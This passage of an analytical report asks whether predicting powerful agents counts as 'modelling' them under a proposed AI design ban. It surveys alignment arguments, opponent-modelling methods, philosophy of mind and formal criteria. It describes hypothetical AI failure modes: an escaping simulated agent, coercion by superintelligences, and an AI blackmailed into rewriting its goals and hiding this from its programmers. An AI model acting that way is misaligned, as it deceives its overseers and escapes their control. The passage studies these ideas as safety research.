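# Whether predicting the outputs of powerful agents counts as modelling them

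## The proposed ban on modelling powerful agents, and three forecasts that test it

An epistemic exclusion is a design limit that stops an AI system from modelling some part of reality, or limits it to certain kinds of models of that part. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what their builders intend. Some alignment researchers have proposed an exclusion for powerful agents, meaning goal-directed systems capable enough that modelling them might be dangerous. Examples include a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe and a rival AI system on Earth.

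A useful AI has to forecast things, however, and powerful agents help produce many of them. AI programs trade shares, AI companies make news, and software agents deal with other software agents. Whether a system that predicts any of this well has modelled the agents behind it depends on what "modelling" means. The original proposal leaves that open, but anyone enforcing the ban needs it settled.

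### Where the proposal comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the limit in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), a short entry for Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment. Under this hypothetical limit, an AI would not model some particular part of "physical or mathematical reality", or would model it only with a class of models too poor to reach the best possible accuracy. Yudkowsky added that if the AI can examine and rewrite itself, the limit should be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would not want to model the excluded part either. Without that condition, an AI that values good predictions has a reason to remove the limit.

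The main example is the "behaviorist genie". A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, the behaviorist kind may not model minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists it beside oracles, which only answer questions, and AIs whose algorithms stay mostly known and fixed. Arbital compares it to a Skinnerian psychologist from the days when scientists thought it disreputable to talk about what goes on inside a person's head. It might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology and still have only a very crude model of the people using it. The hope was that a genie with poor models of minds would find it harder to deceive its programmers or redesign itself, and would be less likely to create suffering minds inside its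 own computations or to reason about hostile superintelligences.

Arbital describes two ways to build one. In the cleaner design, the AI detects when a modelling problem is about to become a mind-modelling problem and routes it to the permitted models. The other design is a system with a known algorithm and no ability to improve itself. Human monitors approve each new subject it may think about, and they never approve distant superintelligences. This takes a lot of vigilance, and Arbital concedes that the monitors would struggle if the system requested a new human-modelling domain every second.

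The detector in the cleaner design must fire every time the AI tries to model a human, and also when it models "something else that was partially affected by humans". That description covers share prices and most of what appears in a newspaper. Alien civilisations should be less trouble, according to the entry, because none are visible and excluding them should leave the rest of the AI's picture of the world undisturbed. An AI trader is harder to exclude because its orders are in the data. The ban is easiest to apply to agents that leave no traces, and few of the agents a working forecaster meets are like that.

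Yudkowsky restated the rule in 2022, in a work of fiction whose characters list safeguards for a limited AI they call the Thing. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* confirms that the list is Yudkowsky's own answer to the problem. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the wording: "The Thing shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." This covers every mind, near or distant. It also defines the banned modelling by how accurately it predicts, which the 2015 definition did only loosely.

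### Four reasons for the ban

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives four reasons why an AI should not think about superintelligent aliens.

One risk is that the AI might end up with a hostile agent inside it. To work out what a superintelligence would do, the AI might run a simulation that reproduces the agent's decision steps exactly or approximately. The simulated agent could then escape the part of the program that holds it. Such a simulation could arise without anyone designing it. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described one way this could happen in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay about a related proposal to avoid modelling humans. They noted that predicting a goal-directed reasoner can reduce to searching a space of candidates that contains goal-directed reasoners. They thought that modelling humans adds only a little to this risk.

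Another is coercion through beliefs about being simulated, which Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains. Suppose an AI cares about what its programmers want, and identifies its programmers as whatever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of that AI, each receiving the same keystrokes. The AI cannot tell which copy it is. Since most copies are in simulations, it concludes that it probably is too, and that the superintelligence causes its keystrokes. The superintelligence can then choose whom the AI treats as its programmers. For this to work, the AI has to reason about the causes of its sense data, and its goals have to depend on what it believes those causes are. It also has to expect that distant superintelligences would care about events here and would reason about their own choices as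 linked to its predictions of them. No signal travels between the two, and according to Arbital, the immediate harm comes from the local AI's model of the superintelligence.

The third reason is blackmail. The AI models a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal, and concludes that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. Like the coercion, this threat can reach the AI only if the AI predicts it.

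The fourth concerns the simulated minds. A detailed enough model of an alien civilisation might contain beings that can suffer, and the AI could do them great wrong merely by thinking, which alignment writers call mindcrime.

The first and last of these are dangerous because the AI runs something. Coercion and blackmail may require only a belief about what the agent would do, however the AI formed it. A ban written to prevent one kind of harm could therefore miss the other.

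The Arbital entry also defends a flat prohibition on the grounds that no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences, at least for an AI short of a "Sovereign", which acts on its own authority at full scale. It concludes that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all, even though the subject would naturally come up if the AI asked, for instance, why the sky shows no sign of other civilisations. This argument is reasonable for aliens but does not carry over to AI systems on Earth, because many people have good reasons to want forecasts of tomorrow's prices, which may depend on what those systems do.

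### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the first of the four reasons in a comment under the entry, calling the worry "really unconcerning". He argued first that the problem arises only if AI development on Earth is so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens becomes by far the most effective way to build a powerful one, and he thought very slow development was a dead end for other reasons. Second, he argued that an AI with that much computing power will already be thinking about how to think, so what matters is whether it judges its own robustness accurately, a problem alignment researchers have to solve anyway. Third, he argued that researchers who raise crazy-sounding concerns without solid support make it harder for anyone to raise real ones.

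Yudkowsky replied that the concern is about an AI with great cognitive power whose goals are designed so that it uses only a fraction of that power. If such an AI thinks deeply about hostile superintelligences, it may come to contain something "smaller than itself but unlimited and hostile", which would not hold back as the AI does. Yudkowsky largely agreed with the point about reputation, and would not put this concern high on a list of things to explain to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

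Christiano's point about slow development seems the weakest of the three. It assumes that the AI studies aliens to become more capable, but an AI might study them just because the question bears on something it is trying to explain. The point about self-knowledge is much stronger. An AI that can tell which thoughts are safe for it hardly needs a list of forbidden ones, so the ban is useful only while builders have powerful systems and cannot trust that judgement. Yudkowsky in effect accepts this, since he confines the worry to machines that are safe only because of their limits. A comment on the coercion entry, evidently also by Christiano, separately questions whether the ban is feasible, since if humans can imagine these scenarios, it is "pretty futile" to try to keep sophisticated AIs from considering them.

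### Whether anyone has tried it

Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that "at present, nobody has investigated how to do this," at least in any reflectively stable way. As of December 2026, no AI developer is on record as having adopted or tested a ban on modelling powerful agents.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test, though it had another purpose. The researchers trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much text about AI each one saw. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the main training data. They then tested the models with questions in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. On the questions drawn from articles, the model trained on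 unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model did so 31% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data reduced the rate to 9%.

Tice and colleagues wanted better behaviour, and their filter removed most of the text about AI but left basic knowledge about it in place. They measured how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" character will act. The filtered model still made this prediction, though a different one, which matters to anyone thinking of enforcing a ban by filtering.

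LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is taking the opposite approach in developing a system called the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that its central component should model other agents' planning and deception, and even forecast the effects of its own answers, while having no goals itself. Training would never reward it for what happens in the world after it gives a prediction. Its data would record most text as a claim by a particular source, so that the system treats an expressed goal as evidence to explain and has no reason to adopt it. The predictor is meant to be safe because it is indifferent to outcomes, whereas the behaviorist genie was meant to be safe partly because of its ignorance.

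LawZero does consider one restriction that looks like the ban. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, to prevent misuse, members of the public should not be able to ask the system about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. The system would still have models of agents, since the same overview says that it should explain everything from the motion of particles to "human and AI behavior". A developer could therefore comply fully with a limit on questions while ignoring a limit on modelling, or the reverse.

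### The basement example

Yudkowsky's 2015 entry describes the problem that makes the ban hard to interpret. Facts are connected to other facts. Yudkowsky asks how anyone would build an AI that was very good at predicting everything else in the world but did not know, or want to know, what was inside your basement. Many simple solutions would probably lead the AI to construct something that "wasn't technically a model of your basement, but played the same role", because this would help it make accurate predictions about everything outside the basement.

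Suppose the basement holds a freezer and a pump, and the AI has to forecast three things outside the basement: the electricity bill, the hum in the kitchen floor and the flow in the outside drain. To get them right, the AI needs one internal quantity that rises and falls with the freezer's motor and another that jumps after heavy rain. An inspector who searched its memory for the label "basement" would find nothing, but a person who could read those two quantities would know roughly what equipment the basement contains and when it runs.

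A second example, from arithmetic, is stricter. Yudkowsky imagines a first-rate mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. This mathematician would have to ignore the digits, because they add up to nine, which shows that the number is divisible by nine. Working out 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) would also show that 333 is not prime. In the basement example, the evidence only makes some contents more likely than others, but here the forbidden fact follows from things that any mathematician must know.

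*Thoughts on Human Models* describes the same problem with the proposal to avoid models of humans. An AI that designs a city's transit system can hardly avoid modelling the passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

So an AI can comply with the wording of an exclusion and still have a working version of what the exclusion was meant to keep out. Readers of the rule will disagree about whether the AI has broken it, because the substitute does the job of a model but no part of the system stands for the basement. Calling the substitute "technically" not a model does not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky's entry suggests a way past it. Most exclusions have a practical purpose, and an imperfect exclusion might be good enough for that purpose. The AI would not need to combine perfect accuracy about everything else with total ignorance of the forbidden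 subject.

### Three forecasts

Three forecasts serve as test cases throughout this report. In each, the forecaster is the AI system being judged, treated as something that assigns probabilities to future observations. We assume that at least some of the AI systems this system deals with are capable enough to count as powerful agents.

Forecast A is tomorrow's price in a market where AI traders are active. The price combines the orders of many participants, human and artificial. The forecaster sees this combined result and a long record of past prices, but not any individual trader's reasoning.

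Forecast B is about whether a news event involving an AI company will happen, such as the release of a new model before the end of the month. A forecaster could count how often such companies have released models in the past. It could also consider what this company wants, what its rivals are about to do, and what the company's own AI systems are advising or building. The two methods might produce the same probability.

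Forecast C concerns the next action of another AI system, such as whether a coding agent will ask permission before it deletes a directory. It forecasts the agent's behaviour directly, rather than a market or news event. Of the three forecasts, it is also the one whose loss would most harm safety work. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats it as part of a core problem in AI safety, predicting whether AI systems will act safely. The paper derives limits on what an observer can infer about a system's beliefs from its past behaviour. In a new environment, past behaviour only partly determines what an observer can predict, because different internal models of the world can produce the same past behaviour and still lead to different choices.

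There are three main answers to whether a forecaster that makes these predictions has modelled the agents:

- Any accurate prediction of what an agent produces is a model of that agent.
- A forecaster models an agent only if it represents the agent internally or runs a simulation of it.
- Whether a forecast counts as modelling depends on the harm that the ban is meant to prevent.

Each has some support in Yudkowsky's own words. The 2022 phrase "predictively-accurate detail" suggests that accuracy is the test. The remark that the substitute is not technically a basement model presupposes that being a model takes more than playing a model's role, which favours looking for a representation or a simulation. The 2015 entry closes with the idea of a level of exclusion good enough for its purpose, which suggests that harm is the test.

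The choice of test matters even for a very simple forecaster. Suppose a short formula forecasts A fairly well from the last thirty days of prices, in a market where AI traders place most of the orders. If the test is accuracy, the formula models the traders and its user has broken the ban. If the test is representation or simulation, the user has not broken it, because nothing in the formula stands for a trader. If the test is harm, the answer depends on whether such a simple formula could ever contain a hostile agent, a suffering mind or a credible threat.

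## Choosing a definition of modelling an agent

Researchers in several fields had to define modelling an agent long before anyone proposed banning it. Those who build game-playing programs needed a name for the part of the program that anticipates an opponent. Philosophers disagreed about when a thing has beliefs, and psychologists disagreed about whether chimpanzees know what other chimpanzees can see. The resulting definitions range from very broad to fairly narrow. There are good arguments for each, but each classifies at least one forecaster in a strange way.

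### Any prediction about an agent

The broadest definition is also the standard one in AI research. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction of some property of the other agent. The property may be its next action, its goal, or only a label such as "aggressive", and the function may compute the prediction in any way. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines opponent modelling in much the same way, and counts predicting where one opposing robot footballer will be a moment from now.

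This definition would make a ban easier to enforce, because enforcers would need only a list of the questions the system answers. A builder could not evade the ban by rearranging the system's internals. The definition would also cover a predictor that serves as a model without being labelled as one, as in the basement example.

The trouble is that a "model" in this sense may contain very little, as is clear from the methods Albrecht and Stone survey. The oldest, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats the frequencies as probabilities. If a coding agent asked permission before 18 of its last 20 deletions, this method gives a 90% chance that it will ask before the next one. Later versions keep separate counts for different circumstances, such as what the agent did last. Conditioning on the last n observations, each with m possible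 values, takes up to m^n distributions, so some researchers instead look up similar past cases or fit a compact structure such as a decision tree or a neural network.

Albrecht and Stone call all of this policy reconstruction, because it rebuilds the agent's policy, the mapping from situations to actions. None of the methods described so far represents what the agent wants, but another branch of policy reconstruction, called utility reconstruction, does. The forecaster assumes that the agent maximises some unknown score, works out which score would make its past moves sensible, and then predicts by maximising that score from the agent's position. Two researchers did this for games such as checkers, estimating how much weight an opponent gave to each feature of the board and how many moves ahead it searched. The method is attractive because knowing an agent's preferences helps to predict its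 behaviour in new situations.

Type-based reasoning starts from a list of complete candidate behaviours, or "types", and shifts probability towards those that predicted the observed actions well. A type can be a black box, so it need not include goals. Plan recognition predicts the agent's goal by looking for goals that would make the observed actions part of a sensible plan. A few versions, built for agents that see only part of their surroundings, also infer the agent's beliefs.

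Beliefs about other minds become central only in recursive reasoning methods. To predict agent B, agent A simulates B's decision given what A thinks B believes. That requires predicting A from B's point of view, and the nesting continues to a fixed depth, where the program uses a crude assumption, such as that the other agent moves at random. One family of these methods distinguishes "sub-intentional" models, which map a history to action probabilities without this nesting, from "intentional" models, which include beliefs about the environment and other agents.

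So under the broad definition, a tally of permission requests is a model just as much as a deep simulation of a rival's reasoning about the forecaster. The tally can hardly contain a hostile agent or a suffering mind, so banning it would rule out a great deal of useful monitoring without preventing any harm. It is also unclear whether the definition covers forecast A, because a share price is not a property of any one trader. Albrecht and Stone include models of groups, but their main examples are teams with roles and joint plans, which traders in a market usually lack.

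### Models with no part that stands for the agent

A narrower rule would forbid only explicit agent models, which are separable parts of the forecaster that represent a particular agent and can be used to predict what that agent would do. Albrecht and Stone contrast these with implicit modelling, in which information about other agents is contained in structures that serve another purpose. One of their examples is a program that treats other agents as part of how its environment changes.

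A poker program can adapt to an opponent without an explicit model of how that opponent plays. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) describes such a program for a two-player form of Texas hold'em with about 3.19 × 10^14 situations that a player can tell apart. A full explicit model would need action probabilities for every one of them, and a match visits only a tiny fraction. The researchers instead prepared a portfolio of strategies in advance, each designed to exploit one earlier opponent without being easy to exploit itself. During a match, the program estimates how much each strategy would win against the current opponent and moves its play towards the better ones, without estimating what the opponent would do with a given hand. In the paper's example, the entire model of the opponent consists of the estimated values of three strategies, which are 10,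 0 and −5.

The researchers ran the program against the entrants of the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition and recalculated the results of the event that rewards total winnings. With only four strategies, all built from records of the previous year's entrants, the program would have won with 317 thousandths of a big blind per hand, against 277 for the runner-up. A larger portfolio scored less, 290, probably because the program had more strategies to try before it could settle on a good one.

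It is hard to say whether this program models its opponent. Bard and colleagues concede in a footnote that the estimated winnings amount to a "low-dimensional representation" of the opponent's strategy. Someone who knew the prepared strategies could use these estimates to learn about the opponent. For example, if the strategy designed to punish over-cautious players is winning, the opponent is probably over-cautious. To prepare the strategies, the team had also explicitly modelled each 2010 entrant before the match. They counted how the entrant had acted in a simplified set of situations, using at least 8.4 million hands per entrant, then computed a robust reply and kept only that reply for the match.

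A ban on explicit models would therefore allow a program that adapts very effectively to its opponents but forbid the permission tally, which represents one particular coding agent and can be queried. It would also give builders a reason to prefer designs that are harder to check, since, as Albrecht and Stone point out, explicit models are easier to inspect directly. The ban would have to specify when it applies, because if it covered only what the system does while forecasting, a developer could do all the explicit modelling beforehand and ship the results.

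### Predicting through beliefs and goals

Perhaps the definition should depend on the kind of reasoning that produces the forecast. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from physical make-up and the laws of physics, and with the design stance, which predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, such as an alarm clock ringing.

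Dennett defines a believer as any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A ban on modelling agents needs a definition that describes the predictor instead. On this definition, a forecaster models an agent when it arrives at its forecast by attributing beliefs and goals to the agent. This closely fits some of the original worries about distant superintelligences, such as blackmail, because an AI can hardly be blackmailed by an agent to which it attributes no goals.

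Dennett's lectern example keeps the definition from being too broad. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett excludes it because describing it that way gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. By the same reasoning, a system that forecasts a price from a formula and then outputs "the market is nervous" has not modelled anybody, because that description was not used to produce the forecast.

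A harder case, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, involves Martians who are so good at physics that they don't need to attribute beliefs to people. They see Wall Street as a swarm of particles, and can predict days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They make forecast A perfectly without treating any trader as an agent.

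Dennett then has the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of the vocal cords. But countless other movements, even those of a different broker, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, Dennett writes, they "have failed to see a real pattern in the world they are observing." Seeing the pattern also makes prediction easier. A human who overhears a woman's phone call and learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate every junction and near-collision on the way.

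Dennett is probably right that the Martians miss something, but as a test for a ban, the definition gives the wrong answer here. To predict the broker's finger movements, the Martians must calculate what happens in the broker's brain in enough detail to reproduce every step of the decision, which makes the calculation a full simulation of the broker. A rule about beliefs and goals would allow this, even though two of Arbital's four reasons for the ban concern simulation. Simulation therefore needs a separate condition.

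Borderline cases will remain whichever definition is chosen. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), held that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that demanding a precise test for them in every possible state of the world destroys them without justification. Dennett accepts that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what a person believes. He also calls the intentional stance "notoriously unable" to predict the exact decisions of stock traders, though it can often support a looser forecast, such as that a certain trader will not buy utilities today.

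### The right answers from a lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that raises the opposite difficulty. Two people typing for an hour could produce only a finite, though enormous, number of conversations. Programmers pick out those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them in the machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one and types its next line. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster," even though it can hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour.

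Block used the machine to argue for psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every actual or possible input even though only one of them was thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour and that its inner process is irrelevant.

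The machine could predict Aunt Bertha perfectly. It contains an explicit agent model, because it has a part that represents her and anyone can query that part. But it never attributes a belief to her, and it reproduces none of the steps by which she would reach an answer. The programmers did that work earlier, much as Bard and colleagues modelled their 2010 opponents before the match. A ban meant to prevent simulated minds would not need to forbid consulting the table, but a ban meant to prevent threats might, because a threat written in Aunt Bertha's lines would still be a threat once someone read it.

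Nobody could build the full machine. Block considers an estimate that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but the example is weaker for anyone judging real systems, which have limited memory. Block does allow that a machine combining modest tables with conversational tricks might do as well as most people.

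Block also imagines a computer that copies a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body, which is the method the Martians use. He thinks the computer would not be intelligent either, even if it controlled a robot that behaved exactly as the person would. If he is right, the Martians' calculation contains no second stockbroker who could suffer or escape. Many philosophers would disagree, and a developer deciding whether to run such a calculation should not assume that Block is right.

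### Reading behaviour and reading minds

Psychologists who study chimpanzees have argued over a version of this problem. In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues reported in 2000 and 2001, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food, some of which only the low-ranking animal could see. It tended to go for the food that its rival could not see, so it seemed to understand what the rival saw. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that a learned rule to avoid food that a dominant animal has faced would explain the result equally well. Their more general objection was that any success in such experiments can be redescribed as the use of a learned rule. A chimpanzee that reasons about seeing must still start from something observable, such as the direction of a face, and one that predicts directly from the direction of the face will behave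 in the same way.

The same holds for forecast C. Two forecasters could have identical track records even if one infers that a coding agent wants to avoid blame and will therefore ask before deleting anything important, while the other has learned that requests for permission follow certain file names.

Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment in 1998 to separate the two explanations, and Povinelli and Vonk supported a version of it. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for their colour, but it can see through only one pair. It then meets people wearing them. It has never watched anyone behave in such goggles, so it has no rule about them to apply and can only use its own experience of wearing them to work out what the people can see.

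Experiments of this design have given mixed results that lean towards mind-reading. Karg and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees discover whether an object was see-through or opaque, then had a person use an object that looked opaque to the animals either way. The chimpanzees ignored what they had learned when following the person's gaze, but used it when competing with the person. Kano and colleagues (2019) let great apes experience a barrier that, close up, was either see-through or opaque, then tracked their eyes as they watched a film of someone behind a similar barrier. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked towards where the person would mistakenly search.

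The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks an ape could pass even the goggles test without any idea of seeing. It might learn that one pair blocks the line between eyes and objects, and use that to predict what the wearer will do. Lurz therefore proposed tests with illusions, in which the other animal misperceives something and a rule about lines of gaze gives the wrong prediction. Karg and colleagues later ran a roughly similar experiment, published in 2016, in which two food sticks of equal size looked unequal to a competitor. Six-year-old children allowed for the competitor's mistaken view. The chimpanzees seemed to at first, but a follow-up suggested they had only assumed the competitor shared their own preference.

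Lurz's objection is logically sound, but it shows less than it appears to. If a predictor uses "blocked line" in every prediction where it would have used "cannot see", then "blocked line" is a substitute of the kind the basement example describes. Andrew Whiten suggested a more useful question, whether one inner state connects many cues to many predictions. Linking 20 cues directly to 20 kinds of behaviour could take up to 400 links, while linking them through a single state takes only 40. On this view, reading minds differs from reading behaviour partly in how the predictor is organised, and inspectors can look for that organisation directly in an AI system, though not in a chimpanzee.

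### Comparing an agent hypothesis with a device hypothesis

A formal criterion could remove some of the judgement from all this. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into two rival hypotheses about a record of behaviour. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system pursues it more or less rationally. Each hypothesis gives the observed actions some probability, averaged over all the devices or all the goals under consideration. If M_d is that probability under the device hypothesis and M_g under the agent hypothesis, and both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

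P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither hypothesis predicted it well, and the device hypothesis ended up with a probability of 0.92.

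The same formulas work on a small version of forecast C. Suppose a forecaster has watched a coding agent delete eight directories. The agent deleted the four that had backups without asking, but asked before deleting the four that had no backups.

For the device hypothesis, the forecaster keeps a separate entry for each kind of situation and initially favours no action in any of them. If the agent has done the same thing on all T visits to a situation, the formula gives that run a probability of 1/(T + 1). Treating each of the eight directories as its own situation, visited once, gives eight factors of 1/2, so M_d = (1/2)^8 = 1/256, or about 0.004.

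Suppose the agent hypothesis has two candidate goals with equal weight. An agent with the goal "protect irreplaceable files, and otherwise do not interrupt the user" would have made all eight choices. The formula allows for an unknown rate of mistakes and gives this record a probability of 1/9. An agent with the goal "finish as fast as possible" would never ask, so only four of the choices fit. The probability under that goal is 1/9 × 1/70 = 1/630. The average is M_g ≈ 0.056, so P(agent) is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.004), or about 94%.

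The device hypothesis can use a better description, with just two situations, "backup" and "no backup". The agent has behaved consistently on four visits to each, so M_d = 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04. P(agent) drops to 58%, although the coding agent has done nothing different. If a ninth directory has no backup, the probability that the agent asks first is still about 87% with either description. Two forecasters can therefore make the same prediction while relying on the agent hypothesis to very different degrees.

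Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and they regard it as a subjective probability. The observer's choice of device hypothesis can matter a great deal. If it covers every possible computer program, with shorter programs more probable, some of those programs are planners with a goal built in. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect but creates the reverse problem. The agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent unless the goals carry an extra penalty too.

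A ban would also be hard to enforce with this criterion, because the criterion classifies the system being watched, while the ban applies to the forecaster watching it. A natural way to connect the two is to say that a forecaster models an agent to the extent that its forecast relies on the agent hypothesis, which would be 94% in one version of the example and 58% in the other. But to calculate that figure, the forecaster has to work out what a rational pursuer of each goal would do. In the grid experiments, the program had to solve the navigation problem for all four balloons before it could score a single path. If the target were a superintelligence, the forecaster would have to do the forbidden modelling to find out whether it was forbidden. An inspector could safely apply the criterion to weak agents, but a forecaster should not apply it to powerful ones.

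*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on a rival definition by Kenton and colleagues (2023) that avoids this calculation. They count a system as an agent if it would behave differently once it knew that its choices had different effects. Their definition also describes the system being watched. A record of past behaviour may not be enough to check whether a system meets it, so checking takes an experiment or a good causal theory.

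### Forecasts A, B and C under each definition

The most defensible definition for judging a forecaster combines parts of these. A forecaster models an agent if its forecast depends on something inside it that stands for the agent's goals or beliefs, or if it runs a simulation of the agent. Nobody needs to have designed or labelled that part, because the poker program shows how easily a builder can do without an explicit model. The definition includes simulation because of the Martians. It permits simple tallies and formulas, but it requires evidence about how the forecaster works.

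The table applies each definition to forecast A made with the thirty-day price formula, and to two ways of making forecasts B and C. For B, the agent is the AI company together with the AI systems that advise it.

| Definition | A: price formula | B: count of similar companies' past releases | B: reasoning about the company's plans | C: tally of the agent's past requests | C: inference from the agent's goals |
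|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prediction about an agent (Albrecht and Stone) | Only if the traders count as a group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit agent model | No | No | Yes, if a separable part stands for the company | Yes | Yes, if a separable part stands for the agent |
| Explicit or implicit agent model | Yes, if the traders' habits shaped the formula | Yes, if the company's own record is in the count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
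| Prediction through beliefs and goals (adapted from Dennett) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mind-reading as opposed to behaviour-reading | No | No | Yes, but the forecast alone cannot show it | No | Yes, but the forecast alone cannot show it |
| Reliance on the agent hypothesis (adapted from Orseau and colleagues) | None | None | Depends on the rival device hypothesis | None | 94% or 58% in the worked example |
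| Goals or beliefs in any form, or a simulation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

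## What a forecaster's accuracy alone can show

Someone enforcing the ban may have only the forecaster's track record as evidence. That record can show that the forecaster represents an agent's goals or beliefs, or simulates the agent, only if such accuracy would be impossible otherwise. For some very simple agents, mathematicians can work out exactly how much information a perfect forecaster must contain. For most real forecasts, accuracy shows much less. Some methods have performance guarantees against any opponent but contain no information about how that opponent thinks.

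### The least that a perfect forecaster must remember

A forecaster needs to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) formalize this idea in *Computational Mechanics* by grouping together all pasts of a process that give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. They call these groups causal states. A biased coin has one causal state, because earlier tosses don't change the odds of the next. A process that alternates forever between 0 and 1 has two, one for each possible last symbol. The current causal state is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that is as useful for forecasting as the whole past.

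Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any forecaster that predicts as well as the causal states allow must distinguish all the pasts that the causal states distinguish, though it may make finer distinctions too. Suppose that rain follows half of all pasts with probability 90% and the other half with probability 10%. A forecaster that distinguishes the two halves has, on average, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each day's weather. One that merges them has to forecast 50% every day, which leaves one bit. So anyone who could read such a forecaster's internal state could work out which causal state the process was in.

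Perfectly predicting an agent that plays tit-for-tat requires something equivalent to the agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move. *Computational Mechanics* covers only forecasts made from a process's own past, but *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extended the theory to processes that respond to inputs, such as an opponent's moves. In the extended theory, tit-for-tat has two causal states, "the opponent just cooperated" and "the opponent just defected". A forecaster must therefore remember one bit to predict the player, and that bit is the player's entire memory. The forecaster updates it after every round, just as the player does, and could play in the player's place without anyone noticing.

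A slightly more forgiving strategy, tit-for-two-tats, defects only after the opponent defects twice in a row. Written as a table, it needs 16 entries, one for each combination of both players' last two moves. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) reduces the table to a machine with three states, which track whether the opponent's current run of defections is zero, one, or at least two moves long. A forecaster could keep all 16 entries, but it would still have to distinguish those three situations.

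However, the equivalence is only with the player's behaviour. A superintelligence might study the game for a year, consider what its opponent wants, and settle on tit-for-tat. Its moves would be the same as those of the two-state machine, so a forecaster would still need just one bit to predict them, and that bit would reproduce none of the superintelligence's reasoning. Causal states set a minimum on what a forecaster must track about an agent's conduct, and this minimum can be very small even if the agent reasons a great deal.

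The theorems also depend on strong assumptions. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, that these do not change over time, and that it must predict futures of every length. A forecaster that predicts only tomorrow can merge histories that differ only in what they imply for next week. An agent that learns usually changes its behaviour over time, so the theory does not straightforwardly apply to it.

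### A thousand small traders and one large one

Forecast A, the market price, involves many agents. Suppose 1,000 traders decide independently each day whether to buy one share, and each buys with probability 0.5. Total purchases average 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 per day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. On roughly 95% of days, the total will be between 469 and 531.

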